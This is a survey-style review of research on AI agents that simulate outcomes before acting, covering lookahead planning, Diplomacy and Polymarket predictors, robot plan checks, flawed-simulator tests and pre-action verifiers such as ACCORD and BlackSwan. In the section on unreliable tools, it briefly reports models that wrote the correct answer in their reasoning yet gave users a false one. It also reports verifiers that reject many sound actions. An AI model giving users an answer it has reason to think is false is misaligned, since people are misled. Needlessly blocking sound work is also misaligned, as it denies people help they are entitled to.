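They traced the decline to the actions inside the simulation. To look two steps ahead, the model has to predict a page and then imagine what the agent would do there. It tended to imagine a helpful action even when the predicted page had no link or button for it. Every candidate then seemed to lead towards success, so the ratings no longer separated good first actions from bad ones. This excessive optimism raises f towards t, and is a different fault from a gradual build-up of small errors.

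The format of the predictions may add to this. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, short descriptions of what changes, which WebDreamer uses, did about as well as predicted page code for short lookaheads but got worse fastest for longer ones. This is probably because such descriptions leave out most of what the agent could click next.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found a similar weakness in planning. When models had to predict the next three actions instead of one, correctness fell steadily in every model tested, even though they could see the results of earlier tool calls.

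Looking further ahead also requires more model calls. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) counts K + 2 calls for one step of lookahead, with one to propose K candidate actions, K to simulate them and one to choose. With five candidates, that is seven calls, compared with one for a plain agent. If the agent then considers five possible follow-ups to each simulated page, the second step needs 25 more predictions.

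An agent that looks only one step ahead can still make progress over many steps. After each action it sees the real page, so its next prediction starts from that page rather than from its previous prediction. Engineers who use learned simulators to train robots use the same idea. *Seer* (2026) notes that one well-known method uses only short rollouts that branch off from real data, which limits the effect of the simulator's errors.

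Single-step accuracy is a poor guide to how far ahead a simulator can be trusted. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a simulator that is not a language model on a navigation task. For nearby goals, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as prediction error fell. For distant goals, the two most accurate versions produced worse plans than choosing actions at random, and the most accurate version did worst.

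Some tasks need more than one step. In the flight example, the right plan was to cancel the old ticket and then book a new one. A simulation of the cancellation alone ends with the customer having no ticket. A judge would reject the action based on that state unless it recognized that the plan was half finished. WebDreamer's middle rating, "on track", allows for unfinished plans, but the judge then has to predict the later steps itself because the simulation doesn't include them.

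### When other people act at the same time

A copy of a website changes little until the agent acts. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two settings that can change a lot without the agent acting. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect together under fixed rules. On Polymarket, people trade shares whose price reflects the chance that some event will happen.

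Ni and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples from each setting, and also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, without training. The models predicted the next state either with everyone's orders or with only the agent's own. An agent choosing its move knows only its own. These are the shares of Diplomacy boards predicted exactly:

| Predictor | Everyone's orders known | Only the agent's orders known |
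|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% |
| Assuming that every known order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% |

In the phases when armies and fleets move and fight, the trained model's accuracy fell from 30.8% to 1.8%. In the other phases it fell from 100% to 40%. One misplaced unit makes the whole board count as wrong, but a score that gives credit for each correct unit also fell, from 97.7 to 84.3. That is close to the 81.5 scored by assuming that nothing moves.

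Larger models, more training data and a record of earlier moves did little to close the gap. Asking the trained model to first predict the other players' orders raised its accuracy only from 20.8% to 22.9%. DipNet, a program trained on far more games to imitate human players, predicted 45.9% of the others' orders correctly. Even when the exact rules engine worked out the results of those predictions, only 24.7% of the boards were right. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from mispredicting what people will choose to do, which perfect knowledge of the rules doesn't fix.

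The loss was smaller on Polymarket, where Qwen3-8B correctly predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same 65.5% of the time when given everyone's orders and 60.2% when given only the agent's. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, knowing the other traders' orders raised accuracy by about 22 points when the agent did nothing, but only about one point when it placed a large order, because a large order could move the price on its own.

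To check an action, a model has to predict the action's effect, and models that forecast prices well did not necessarily understand the effect of the agent's own order. Ni and colleagues tested this by reversing the agent's orders, swapping purchases and sales, and checking whether the predicted price shifted in the expected direction. They took the expected direction from average responses in past trading, since nobody can rerun the market. The trained models got the direction right only 52% of the time. GPT-6-Luna was much worse at forecasting prices but got the direction right 94% of the time.

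#### Plans that work only in the simulation

Diplomacy has an exact rules engine, so Ni and colleagues could test whole plans. DipNet chose the agent's orders for ten phases on boards that a language model predicted. The researchers then replayed the same orders in the real game, where DipNet also controlled the six opponents. A plan succeeded if the agent ended with at least as many supply centres as it started with.

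| Simulator | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, everyone's orders known | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, only the agent's orders known | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol, only the agent's orders known | 83.6% | 39.8% |

When the agent played directly in the real game, it succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% in the simulator. The agent responded to each new board in both cases, so the gap measures how much the simulator overestimates success. The simulated opponents are apparently easier to hold off than the real ones. The success rate dropped further, to 42.2%, when the agent carried out ten phases of orders planned for the wrong boards, because it had no chance to adjust. An agent that looks one phase ahead and then checks the real board would avoid much of this further drop, but its simulator would still overestimate success.

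Over five steps, Qwen3-8B scored 55.4 for correct units when it worked from its own predicted boards and 86.5 when it saw the true board at each step. When it was given everyone's orders, the scores were 94.1 and 97.9, respectively. The trained models forecast Polymarket prices a day ahead slightly better in a single prediction than in a chain of 24 hourly predictions, even though the chain received the actual trading activity every hour.

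#### More candidates, no more gain

In the test closest to an agent's ordinary use of simulation, the agent proposed up to ten sets of orders at each movement phase. The simulator predicted the board after each set, and the agent chose the set whose predicted board gave it the most supply centres, counting surviving units as a small bonus.

When everyone's orders were known, the agent gained more supply centres by considering more candidates, and the best-trained simulator did nearly as well as the exact engine. When only the agent's own orders were known, the same simulator gave almost no gain. As Ni and colleagues then raised the number of candidates to 32, the predicted gain from the chosen orders kept growing but the actual gain did not.

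This is nearly the worst case of the selection overestimate described in best-of-N theory. If the predictions had been even modestly informative about which candidate was better, the realised gain should also have grown, though more slowly. The test also controls well for extra sampling, since the agent and its way of proposing candidates stayed the same and the only change was knowledge of the other players' orders, which is not available in a real game.

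The simulator was more useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained a small model to copy the agent's orders from successful games. Trained on 1,000 real games, it succeeded 47.5% of the time. Adding 1,000 simulated games raised this to 53.5%, almost as much as adding 1,000 more real ones (54.0%). A model first trained on 320,000 examples to predict boards reached 59.5% with the original 1,000 real games.

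### One robot, two simulators

Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, tested simulators of different quality on a cheap robot arm that moves coloured blocks. GPT-4o looks at the scene and proposes three plans. A simulator predicts the scene after each step, as a grid of visual features instead of a picture, and a trained critic estimates whether the goal would be met. If no plan passes, GPT-4o can try again up to twice, after which the robot carries out the best plan unverified. The robot attempted six tasks ten times with each method:

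| Method | Successful attempts out of 60 | Executed plans that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, first plan | 32 (53.3%) | 93.3% |
| Simulator that generates pictures | 28 (46.7%) | 93.3% |
| Older feature-based simulator, RLA-WM | 37 (61.7%) | 95.0% |
| Verify2Act's simulator | 50 (83.3%) | 100% |

Verify2Act had 18 more successes than GPT-4o alone, but better plans can explain at most four of them, because GPT-4o's first plan was wrong in only four of 60 attempts. The rest came from fewer slips in gripping and placing blocks, although every method used the same motor skills. Perhaps simulation filters out plans that are harder to carry out, but with ten attempts per task, part of the difference could be luck.

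With the older simulator, 38% of plans never passed the critic's check, but the robot carried them out anyway. They succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for plans that had passed, so passing the check was no sign that a plan would work. With so few attempts, the eight-point difference could easily be chance, and gripper slips would partly hide the value of even a good check. With Verify2Act's own simulator, every plan the robot carried out had passed the check, so the same comparison isn't possible.

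To avoid the slips, Eze and Crick had each simulator rank the possible plans for 42 real scenes without moving the robot. Using the raw camera image, Verify2Act's simulator ranked a correct plan first in 71% of scenes and the older one in 24%, compared with about 6% for guessing. When software first located the blocks and redrew the scene in the style of the training images, Verify2Act's simulator reached 97.6% and the older one 71.4%. Giving the older simulator a more accurate picture of the current scene therefore helped as much as replacing it with Verify2Act's.

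## Whether models use a simulation's result well

A correct prediction doesn't help an agent that never asks for it, misreads it or doesn't act on it. These faults are usually hard to distinguish from bad simulation, because either can make an agent fail. Two experiments separate them by controlling the simulator. One uses an exact simulator, and the other uses one with a deliberate flaw.

### Agents with an exact simulator

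In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a copy of the environment to use as a simulator. At each turn, the model chose up to three actions and decided whether to take them in the real environment or in the copy. If it chose the copy, it saw up to three images of what happened there, and the real environment did not change.

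The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding an object inside a 3D building, moving blocks with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. Each model attempted them in three modes:

- **Hidden.** The prompt doesn't mention the simulator.
- **Optional.** The model may simulate whenever it chooses.
- **Compulsory.** The prompt tells the model to simulate before every real action.

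| Model | Tasks in which it used the optional simulator | Success, hidden | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
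| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

With the optional simulator, six models did worse by four to eight points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one and two points, which could easily be chance.

GPT-5 improved more on the frozen lake than it did on average. Its success there rose from 77% to 89% with the optional simulator and 91% with the compulsory one. One would expect a check to help on this task, since one wrong step ends the attempt and the routes are short. But compulsory simulation lowered GPT-5-mini's success on the same task from 86% to 67%.

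The results for compulsory simulation probably exaggerate the harm, because simulated turns counted towards a limit of 15 per task. GPT-4o-mini used 14.4 turns on average and spent 12.3 of them simulating, which left about two for real actions. It used 9.3 turns when the simulator was hidden.

The optional results are also hard to interpret. In the optional mode, Qwen2.5-VL-72B simulated in only 0.3% of the navigation tasks, yet its result differed from the hidden mode in 31% of them. Nearly all of those differences must come from chance or from the longer prompt. The experiment therefore shows that access to an exact simulator didn't reliably help these models, but it doesn't show that using the simulator caused the whole decline.

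The models used the simulator even less often when answering questions about images, where it was a video generator. Five of the nine used it on fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never did. Average accuracy changed by at most one point.

### Kinds of misuse

Qian and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the result differed between modes and drew up categories to explain what went wrong. GPT-4o then applied the categories to the remaining cases. Its main explanation matched the human one in 82% of the 60 cases.

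Models sometimes skipped a useful simulation or were too vague about what to simulate. In other cases, they misread the result. In the agent tasks, the most common problem came after the simulation, when models repeated the same actions or kept making new plans without carrying any of them out. Tasks with more simulations had lower success rates, but this doesn't show that simulating caused the failures, since a model that is already struggling will probably simulate more.

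Models also tended to simulate only the answer they already favoured. If that answer was wrong, a plausible picture of it could make the model more confident in it. This risk is especially high with a video generator, which is designed to draw whatever the request describes. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several competing possibilities and comparing them with what the model has observed.

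They also report that agents often discounted what the simulator showed. The prompts may have encouraged this by calling the simulator's output "predictive, not authoritative", even when the simulator was an exact copy.

### A simulator with a deliberate flaw

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a simulator's error would lead them to the wrong decision. Each problem describes a stream of requests to a computer system that runs language models for many users at once. The model being tested has to choose which of four designs for the system has the shortest delay. It can read a specification of the system, the simulator's code and the simulator's predictions, but it can't run anything.

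The researchers altered one computation in the simulator and kept the original as the oracle. They looked for pairs of workloads on which the altered simulator ranked the same design first. A problem is "upheld" if the oracle also ranks that design first, and "overturned" if the oracle ranks another design higher.

In one pair, a design can finish each request on the machine where it started or move it to a less busy one. All transfers leaving a machine share one network connection, but the altered simulator gives them separate connections, so it underestimates the cost of moving. These are the delays that 95% of requests stay within:

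| Workload | Moving, altered simulator | Moving, original simulator | Staying, both simulators | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transfers | 2.83 s | 3.03 s | 3.47 s | Moving |
| Larger transfers | 1.65 s | 2.06 s | 1.82 s | Staying |

Both rows have the same flaw, so a model can't solve both problems just by noticing it. The model also has to estimate whether the extra delay is large enough to change the order.

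There were 29 such pairs, and each of thirteen models attempted them three times, which makes 87 attempts at each kind of problem. A model first chose a design. It then received a request to review its choice and name any limitation of the simulator that mattered. The table gives the number of correct choices out of 87:

| Model | Upheld, first choice | Upheld, after review | Overturned, first choice | Overturned, after review | Overall accuracy after review |
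|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 80 | 86 | 86 | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57 | 69 | 80 | 81 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81 | 82 | 14 | 32 | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87 | 84 | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 | 76 | 3 | 34 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87 | 72 | 2 | 19 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87 | 86 | 0 | 16 | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 67 | 35 | 49 | 67% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86 | 83 | 16 | 26 | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | 87 | 0 | 2 | 51% |
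| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 71 | 19 | 39 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83 | 84 | 3 | 5 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86 | 86 | 1 | 0 | 49% |

A model that always followed the altered simulator would score 50%, and several models scored little higher. GPT-5.6 Terra kept 83% of the sound recommendations but also about 74% of the misleading ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that a recommendation was sound. GPT-6 Astra never kept a misleading recommendation, and after review it rejected only seven sound ones.

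Other versions of the test would not have shown these differences. With no simulator, every model scored between 20% and 37% (guessing would score 25%). With the original simulator, every model except Grok 4.7 scored at least 97%.

### Judging whether a flaw matters

About a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. Of these 319 responses, 190 kept a misleading recommendation, 102 abandoned a sound one, and 27 replaced a misleading one with another wrong design. Okcu and colleagues also report a gap between an agent's beliefs and its actions in a simple grid world.

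In the network example, the models chose the right design when they estimated the corrected delay. With smaller transfers, GPT-6.1 Sol found the flaw, estimated a delay of about 3.03 seconds and kept the original design. With larger transfers, Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated 2.02 seconds, close to the true 2.06, and correctly switched designs. But it wrongly switched with smaller transfers too, citing "severe contention" without working out how much delay that would add.

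Telling a model to look for flaws doesn't necessarily improve its decisions. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to compare the simulator's code with the specification, it identified the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. It solved 25 more overturned problems but 16 fewer upheld ones. GPT-5.6 Luna also found more flaws but made slightly fewer correct choices overall.

A more specific instruction worked better in a smaller test. During the review, models were asked to consider whether the flaw affected every design equally, and whether there was evidence that it cancelled out a design's advantage. The number of pairs with both problems solved rose from 31 to 37 out of 60 in one batch, and from 30 to 37 in another. Asking whether the flaw affects every design equally makes sense because an error that adds the same delay to all of them doesn't change their order.

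### What the review corrected

Across all thirteen models, the review corrected 179 choices and introduced 50 new errors. Of the corrections, 142 replaced a misleading recommendation, while 46 of the new errors replaced a sound one.

The balance between corrections and new errors varied a great deal between models. GPT-5.6 Sol made 31 corrections and ten new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 and 15, a net gain of only two. The two best models had at first rejected too many sound recommendations, and they improved mainly by reversing those rejections. GPT-6 Astra reversed 14 and made one new error.

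Twelve of the thirteen models ended with more correct choices than they started with, a better outcome than in Huang and colleagues' early experiments on self-review. But besides asking models to reconsider, the review directed their attention to the simulator's limitations, and they could open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the altered code in 4% of conversations before its first choice and in 80% by the end.

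Half the recommendations in this test were misleading by design, which favours a suspicious model. When more of the starting choices are right, a review can spoil more of them, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. At GPT-6 Astra's final rates of repairing bad recommendations and spoiling good ones, reviewing the simulator's recommendations works better than following them as long as the simulator is right less than about 92% of the time. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the limit is about 82%. Above these limits, the models would spoil more good recommendations than they repaired bad ones, assuming their rates stayed the same.

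### Too little trust and too much

The same model can ignore a good simulation and trust a bad one, and these two errors need opposite fixes. With the original simulator, Grok 4.7 still made 18 errors, each time questioning sound measurements and switching away from the right design. With the altered simulator, it kept 29 misleading recommendations even after identifying the flaw.

Language models can accept wrong results from other tools even when they could find the right answer themselves. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models altered results from web searches, assistant models and arithmetic programs. On average, the models repeated plausible false search results 68% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano could solve 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but it adopted the altered result on 60% of those. Some models questioned a result in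 their reasoning, and even wrote down the correct answer, but still gave the user the false one. Instructions to verify results made the models less likely to adopt false ones from all three tools.

More capable models are not always better at judging when to trust a tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that stronger language models deferred more completely to a specialised prediction tool. In SIRIS, however, newer models from the same family tended to judge the simulator better, possibly because they could read its code and so had grounds for disagreeing with it.

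Rejecting a bad result helps only if the model can do better without it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested older models with true search results, misleading ones and none at all. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with true results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones, so ignoring the misleading results would have saved most of its score. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 with no results, so it had almost nothing to gain by ignoring misleading ones. A single early error did much less damage when later searches returned true results, which is encouraging for agents that look at the real state after each action.

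### When the model is its own simulator

In both main experiments, the simulator was separate from the model. A model that simulates internally doesn't have to call a tool, so the low usage rates that Qian and colleagues measured may not apply to it. But the habit of simulating only a favoured answer could be worse in such a model, because the same beliefs produce both the proposal and the prediction. Their results also suggest that more accurate predictions won't necessarily make a model act better.

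*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) tested this directly with Agima, a single model that proposes moves, draws the resulting scene and decides what to do next. It saw the real scene only once every five moves. The researchers replaced its drawings with blank images, with the last real scene, or with true images of what its moves would do:

| Task | Own drawings | Blank images | Last real scene | True images |
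|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 40% | 1% | 0% | 43% |
| Pacman | 37% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Maze | 40% | 8% | 8% | 69% |
| Pushing a block | 18% | 1% | 0% | 47% |

The model clearly used the images it drew, although its performance may have collapsed with blank images partly because it had never trained on them. Better predictions would more than double its success in Pacman but add only three points in Sokoban, so most of its remaining failures in Sokoban must have other causes, such as poor choices of moves.

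Training can also teach a model when to look ahead. Agima first learned from examples that sometimes compared two plans even when the first one worked. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for solving puzzles. When the model imagined a second plan, the first had failed 32% of the time before this stage and 100% of the time after it. *Thinking with Imagination* (2026) rewards the decision more directly, with a bonus when using a simulator gives a better answer than responding immediately and a penalty when it gives a worse one.

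Models would probably use the result of an internal simulation less well than the SIRIS results suggest. In SIRIS, GPT-6 Astra could compare the simulator's code with a correct specification, but a model can't inspect its own weights to find an error. Own-error dependence may also make it judge its own prediction more leniently. An airline agent with the written policy in its prompt does have a specification to compare the prediction with. As in SIRIS, it would then have to judge whether any mismatch affects the choice. A wrong refund date matters little if every plan involves the same refund, but a wrong rule about who may cancel could change which plan is best.

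## Combining simulation with read-only checks of the real environment

An agent that is unsure of its prediction can often find the answer with a read-only check, such as looking up when a customer bought a ticket. It uses simulation to identify what could go wrong, then checks the real environment to find out whether that problem exists.

### Looking instead of thinking again

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied failures on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out a user's requests in nine simulated apps for things like email, payments and shopping. The paper used another model to label the causes of 30 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini. In 11 attempts, the agent lacked a fact it could have looked up. For example, an agent that had to delete a payment card everywhere deleted it from one app and assumed no other app stored it. In another ten, the agent had already seen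 the fact it needed but acted against it.

The ACCORD method pauses the agent before every action that would change the environment. A second agent reads the history, makes read-only calls to fill in missing facts, and approves or rejects the action. If it rejects the action, it passes on what it observed but not its reasoning, so the first agent can respond to facts rather than an opinion.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with an agent that reviews its own actions without looking anything up, and with simple additions to the prompt. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-5-mini completed:

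| Agent | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Reviews each action without new observations | 60.1% | 40.1% |
| Prompt says to inspect data instead of guessing | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Prompt also says to explore the apps first | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Full ACCORD | 78.0% | 62.6% |

The agent performed slightly worse when it reviewed its actions without checking the apps. It often confidently rejected a good action based on a false assumption about the apps.

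On the challenge tasks, the two additions to the prompt produced 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained, and the second agent produced the other 2.2. On the normal tasks, the second agent produced 6.0 of the 14.3 points gained. Much of the benefit therefore comes from getting the agent to check the environment at all, which requires only changes to the prompt. Timing also matters. An instruction to explore at the start, used alone, lowered success on the normal tasks to 61.9%. At that stage the agent doesn't yet know which facts it will need, and it may have lost track of them by the time it acts.

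### Trying to prove an action wrong

ACCORD looks for evidence that the conditions for an action hold. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wrong action can pass every check of this kind. In its example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount of the bill and the guest list on the invitation. Both are correct, but one guest had cancelled by message, so splitting the bill among everyone on the list would be wrong.

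Suppose the bill was $120 and the invitation lists four people, including the user. The agent proposes to request $30 from each of the other three. Their method, BlackSwan, would handle this in four steps:

1. **Expect.** The model states what the action should achieve, which is that everyone who attended pays an equal share.
2. **Suspect.** Before looking at anything new, it lists up to five specific ways in which that statement could be false. Each has to concern a particular part of the proposed action. One might be that somebody on the guest list didn't come.
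3. **Test.** It looks for evidence about each suspicion, either in what it has already seen or through read-only probes, such as searching the guests' messages. It must mark every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. "Deferred" means that no available observation can settle it.
4. **Execute or redraft.** A single confirmed suspicion blocks the action. Here the cancellation message confirms one, so the agent writes a new request for $40 from each of the two guests who came, and checks that in the same way. If it confirms no suspicion, it carries out the action.

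The name refers to an example associated with the philosopher Karl Popper. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. The model writes down possible problems before it checks for them because it might otherwise list only those it predicts it will rule out.

A recorded case shows how much the question matters. A user asked whether they had returned a crescent wrench this month or last. The agent searched the names of returned products for "crescent wrench", found nothing and proposed to answer no. ACCORD's second agent checked the returns and found a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench", but approved the answer because the name didn't contain the phrase. BlackSwan raised the possibility that a crescent wrench was listed under another name. It searched the shop's catalogue, found that the shop classes this product as a crescent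 wrench, and changed the answer to yes.

Oh and colleagues compared four agents on AppWorld, all using the open model Qwen3.5-27B. ACE, one of the four, gives the agent a playbook of strategies and pitfalls drawn from training tasks. They ran each agent with and without the model's option to reason at length:

| Agent | Normal tasks, with reasoning | Challenge tasks, with reasoning | Normal tasks, without | Challenge tasks, without |
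|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 72.4% | 58.4% | 70.0% | 48.0% |
| ACE | 80.2% | 65.5% | 74.2% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD | 79.4% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 55.0% |
| BlackSwan | 88.3% | 84.7% | 84.1% | 81.5% |

BlackSwan did better without long reasoning than any of the others with it. The plain agent already had instructions to make sure everything was working before any irreversible change, so such a general warning is evidently a poor substitute for a specific check.

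The table probably exaggerates BlackSwan's lead over ACCORD. Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD from its paper because its code was not public, and they gave every agent one worked example. With three examples, ACCORD's score on the challenge tasks rose to 71.9% with reasoning and 69.3% without. BlackSwan's score without reasoning varied by only about three points with the number of examples. BlackSwan still led by roughly 12 points.

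BlackSwan also raised the success rates of three other models on the challenge tasks, from 12.2% to 27.6% for a small Qwen model, from 53.0% to 73.9% for MiniMax M2.7, and from 77.5% to 83.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Of the three, ACCORD helped only MiniMax M2.7.

### Better questions or more observations?

BlackSwan might do better because it looks for evidence against an action, or simply because it looks at more things. Oh and colleagues tested part of this by changing two features of BlackSwan separately. The model asked either how the action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right. It also either wrote its points down before looking or formed them as it went along. These are the success rates on the challenge tasks without long reasoning:

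| Question | Written down first | Formed while looking |
|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What has to be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for ways to refute the action added 5.6 points when the model wrote its suspicions down first, and almost nothing when it didn't. Even the weakest version scored about 25 points above the plain agent's 48.0%. Most of BlackSwan's gain must therefore come from what all four versions share, such as pausing before each change and probing the apps. The versions presumably also share rules that have little to do with refutation, such as reading a tool's documentation before calling it.

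The experiment didn't hold the number of observations constant, so even the 5.6 points may partly reflect extra observations. In the main comparison, BlackSwan made 0.76 new reads per check on tasks it completed and 0.91 on tasks it failed, while ACCORD made 0.33 and 0.26. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures and 11.3% of BlackSwan's, none of the checks read anything from the app where the mistake was. Asking how an action could fail may help mainly by getting the agent to look in places it would otherwise ignore. An experiment that gave every version the same number of observations could tell these explanations apart.

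### Predictions that can only rule plans out

BlackSwan uses prediction to decide what to look at, while *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) uses it to decide what the agent can skip checking.

The agent begins with several candidate plans and a list of the facts that each one needs. If the task is to cool an apple and put it in the microwave, those facts include where the apple is and whether the microwave is open. The agent keeps observed facts and predicted facts in separate lists. For each unknown fact, a model estimates the probability μ that it is true and its own uncertainty σ about that estimate. The agent then looks at the real environment if

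|μ − 0.5| < ε or σ > τ

where ε and τ are fixed thresholds. In other words, it looks when the prediction is close to a coin toss or the model is unsure of it. Otherwise it accepts the prediction for the time being and drops every plan that needs the opposite to be true.

Before acting, the agent checks that every fact the best remaining plan needs has been observed or follows logically from observed facts. The model also makes each prediction from observed facts only, so one wrong prediction can't become the basis for the next, as it can in a rollout.

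Qu derives a guarantee from this separation:

chance that the chosen plan is feasible ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p)

where ε(p) is the chance that the agent observed fact p wrongly, and the sum covers every fact it has established since the start. With five such facts and a 1% chance of error in each, the plan is feasible at least 95% of the time. Errors in the predictions don't appear in the formula at all.

The guarantee holds only if the final check is sound, which requires a correct account of what each action does. That may be a reasonable requirement in a simulated kitchen, but models get these effects wrong in business software with hidden rules.

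Wrong predictions can also make the agent miss a good plan. In the published procedure, the agent doesn't observe a fact after predicting it. If the best remaining plan needs a predicted fact that doesn't follow from the observed ones, the plan fails the final check and the agent has to start planning again.

On the 134 household tasks of ALFWorld, the method succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier method and 74% for a plain agent. The 0.4-point lead over the best earlier method is about half a task, so the ablation is better evidence for the design. Without the final check on observed facts, the failure rate rose from 2% to 9%, and the agent replanned six times instead of three. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, the method scored 58.6, compared with 54.8 for the best alternative, which predicts missing facts without checking them.

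The high ALFWorld score also depends on learning from earlier failures. Success rose from 88% in the first round to about 98% after three or four rounds of refinement. Some of the agent's observations are not strictly read-only, since it may have to open a container to see inside. That is harmless in a kitchen, but an agent with access to a bank account would need a stricter rule about what it can do to make an observation.

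### Choosing what to check

An agent that probes only its uncertain beliefs misses the mistakes it is confident about. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) shows that if a model is confident about a share c of its false beliefs, this kind of probing can find at most a share 1 − c of them. Qu's method has a final check that prevents a confident mistake from justifying a bad plan, although the mistake can still eliminate a good one. An agent without this check would act on the mistake.

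Song and Cai's own method, EnvProbe, scores each belief by its importance to the task, its connection to the next action, the time since the agent last checked it, and the model's stated uncertainty. The agent probes the highest-scoring belief if its score is above a threshold. Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini, now an old model, in small artificial environments where each probe used up one of a limited number of steps.

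In an environment where tools depend on one another, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when it probed at regular intervals. Leaving the model's stated uncertainty out of the score raised the share of correct beliefs to 48.8% but lowered task completion from 20.5% to 8.2%, probably because the agent used too many of its steps on probes. The best probe is therefore one whose answer could change the next action, which isn't always the one that corrects the most beliefs.

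### What checking costs

Checking with BlackSwan is expensive. At a common price for tokens, the plain agent cost about $0.05 per challenge task with Qwen3.5-27B and long reasoning, ACCORD $0.13 and BlackSwan $0.45. BlackSwan cost 9.4 times as much as the plain agent, compared with 7.4 times on the normal tasks. But it also completed many more tasks. Each additional completed task cost about $1.50 with BlackSwan and $1.60 with ACCORD.

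*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how many model calls and tokens a simpler check adds on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. A planner chose the next step, an actor wrote the tool call, and a verifier approved or rejected it, with the same small model in all three roles. The verifier read only text and did not probe the environment. Even so, the agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as a plain agent and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

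Tokens increase faster than calls because each call usually rereads the conversation so far. If every call adds L tokens to the history and rereads all of it, n calls process

L + 2L + … + nL = L × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. A task that needs twice as many calls then uses almost four times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues didn't measure cost at different task lengths, but their most expensive conversations fit this pattern. With the 9-billion-parameter model GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, checking raised the median from about 43,000 tokens to 81,000. At the 95th percentile it raised the figure from 129,000 to 355,000. Each extra call also delays the reply to the customer.

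#### Blocked actions

Blocking an action helps only if the agent can find a better one. The verifier caught up to 94% of rule-breaking proposals, yet no agent completed more than 5.3% of its tasks without a violation. Conversations with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, those with rejections alone 18.7%, and those with both 7.7%. Harder tasks probably cause more rejections and errors, so these figures don't measure how much harm the blocks did. The larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, did not improve further when given more than 30 turns in the shop.

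In one airline conversation, a customer asked for a refund on a basic economy ticket and said they had bought it ten hours earlier. The agent looked up the reservation, which showed that the ticket was bought earlier than that, but still planned to issue the refund, so the lookup alone was not enough. The verifier compared the plan with the record and blocked the refund. The agent then explained the rule and transferred the customer to a person.

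BlackSwan rejects 54.4% of the actions it checks, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. Oh and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected actions would have worked, but they do report how often each method rejected the agent's proposal to declare a task finished. BlackSwan did so in 20.7% of the tasks that ended in failure and 2.9% of those that ended in success. For ACCORD the figures were 1.8% and 4.1%. A rejection at that point was therefore a sign of failure for BlackSwan but not for ACCORD, though BlackSwan still missed most of the failures.

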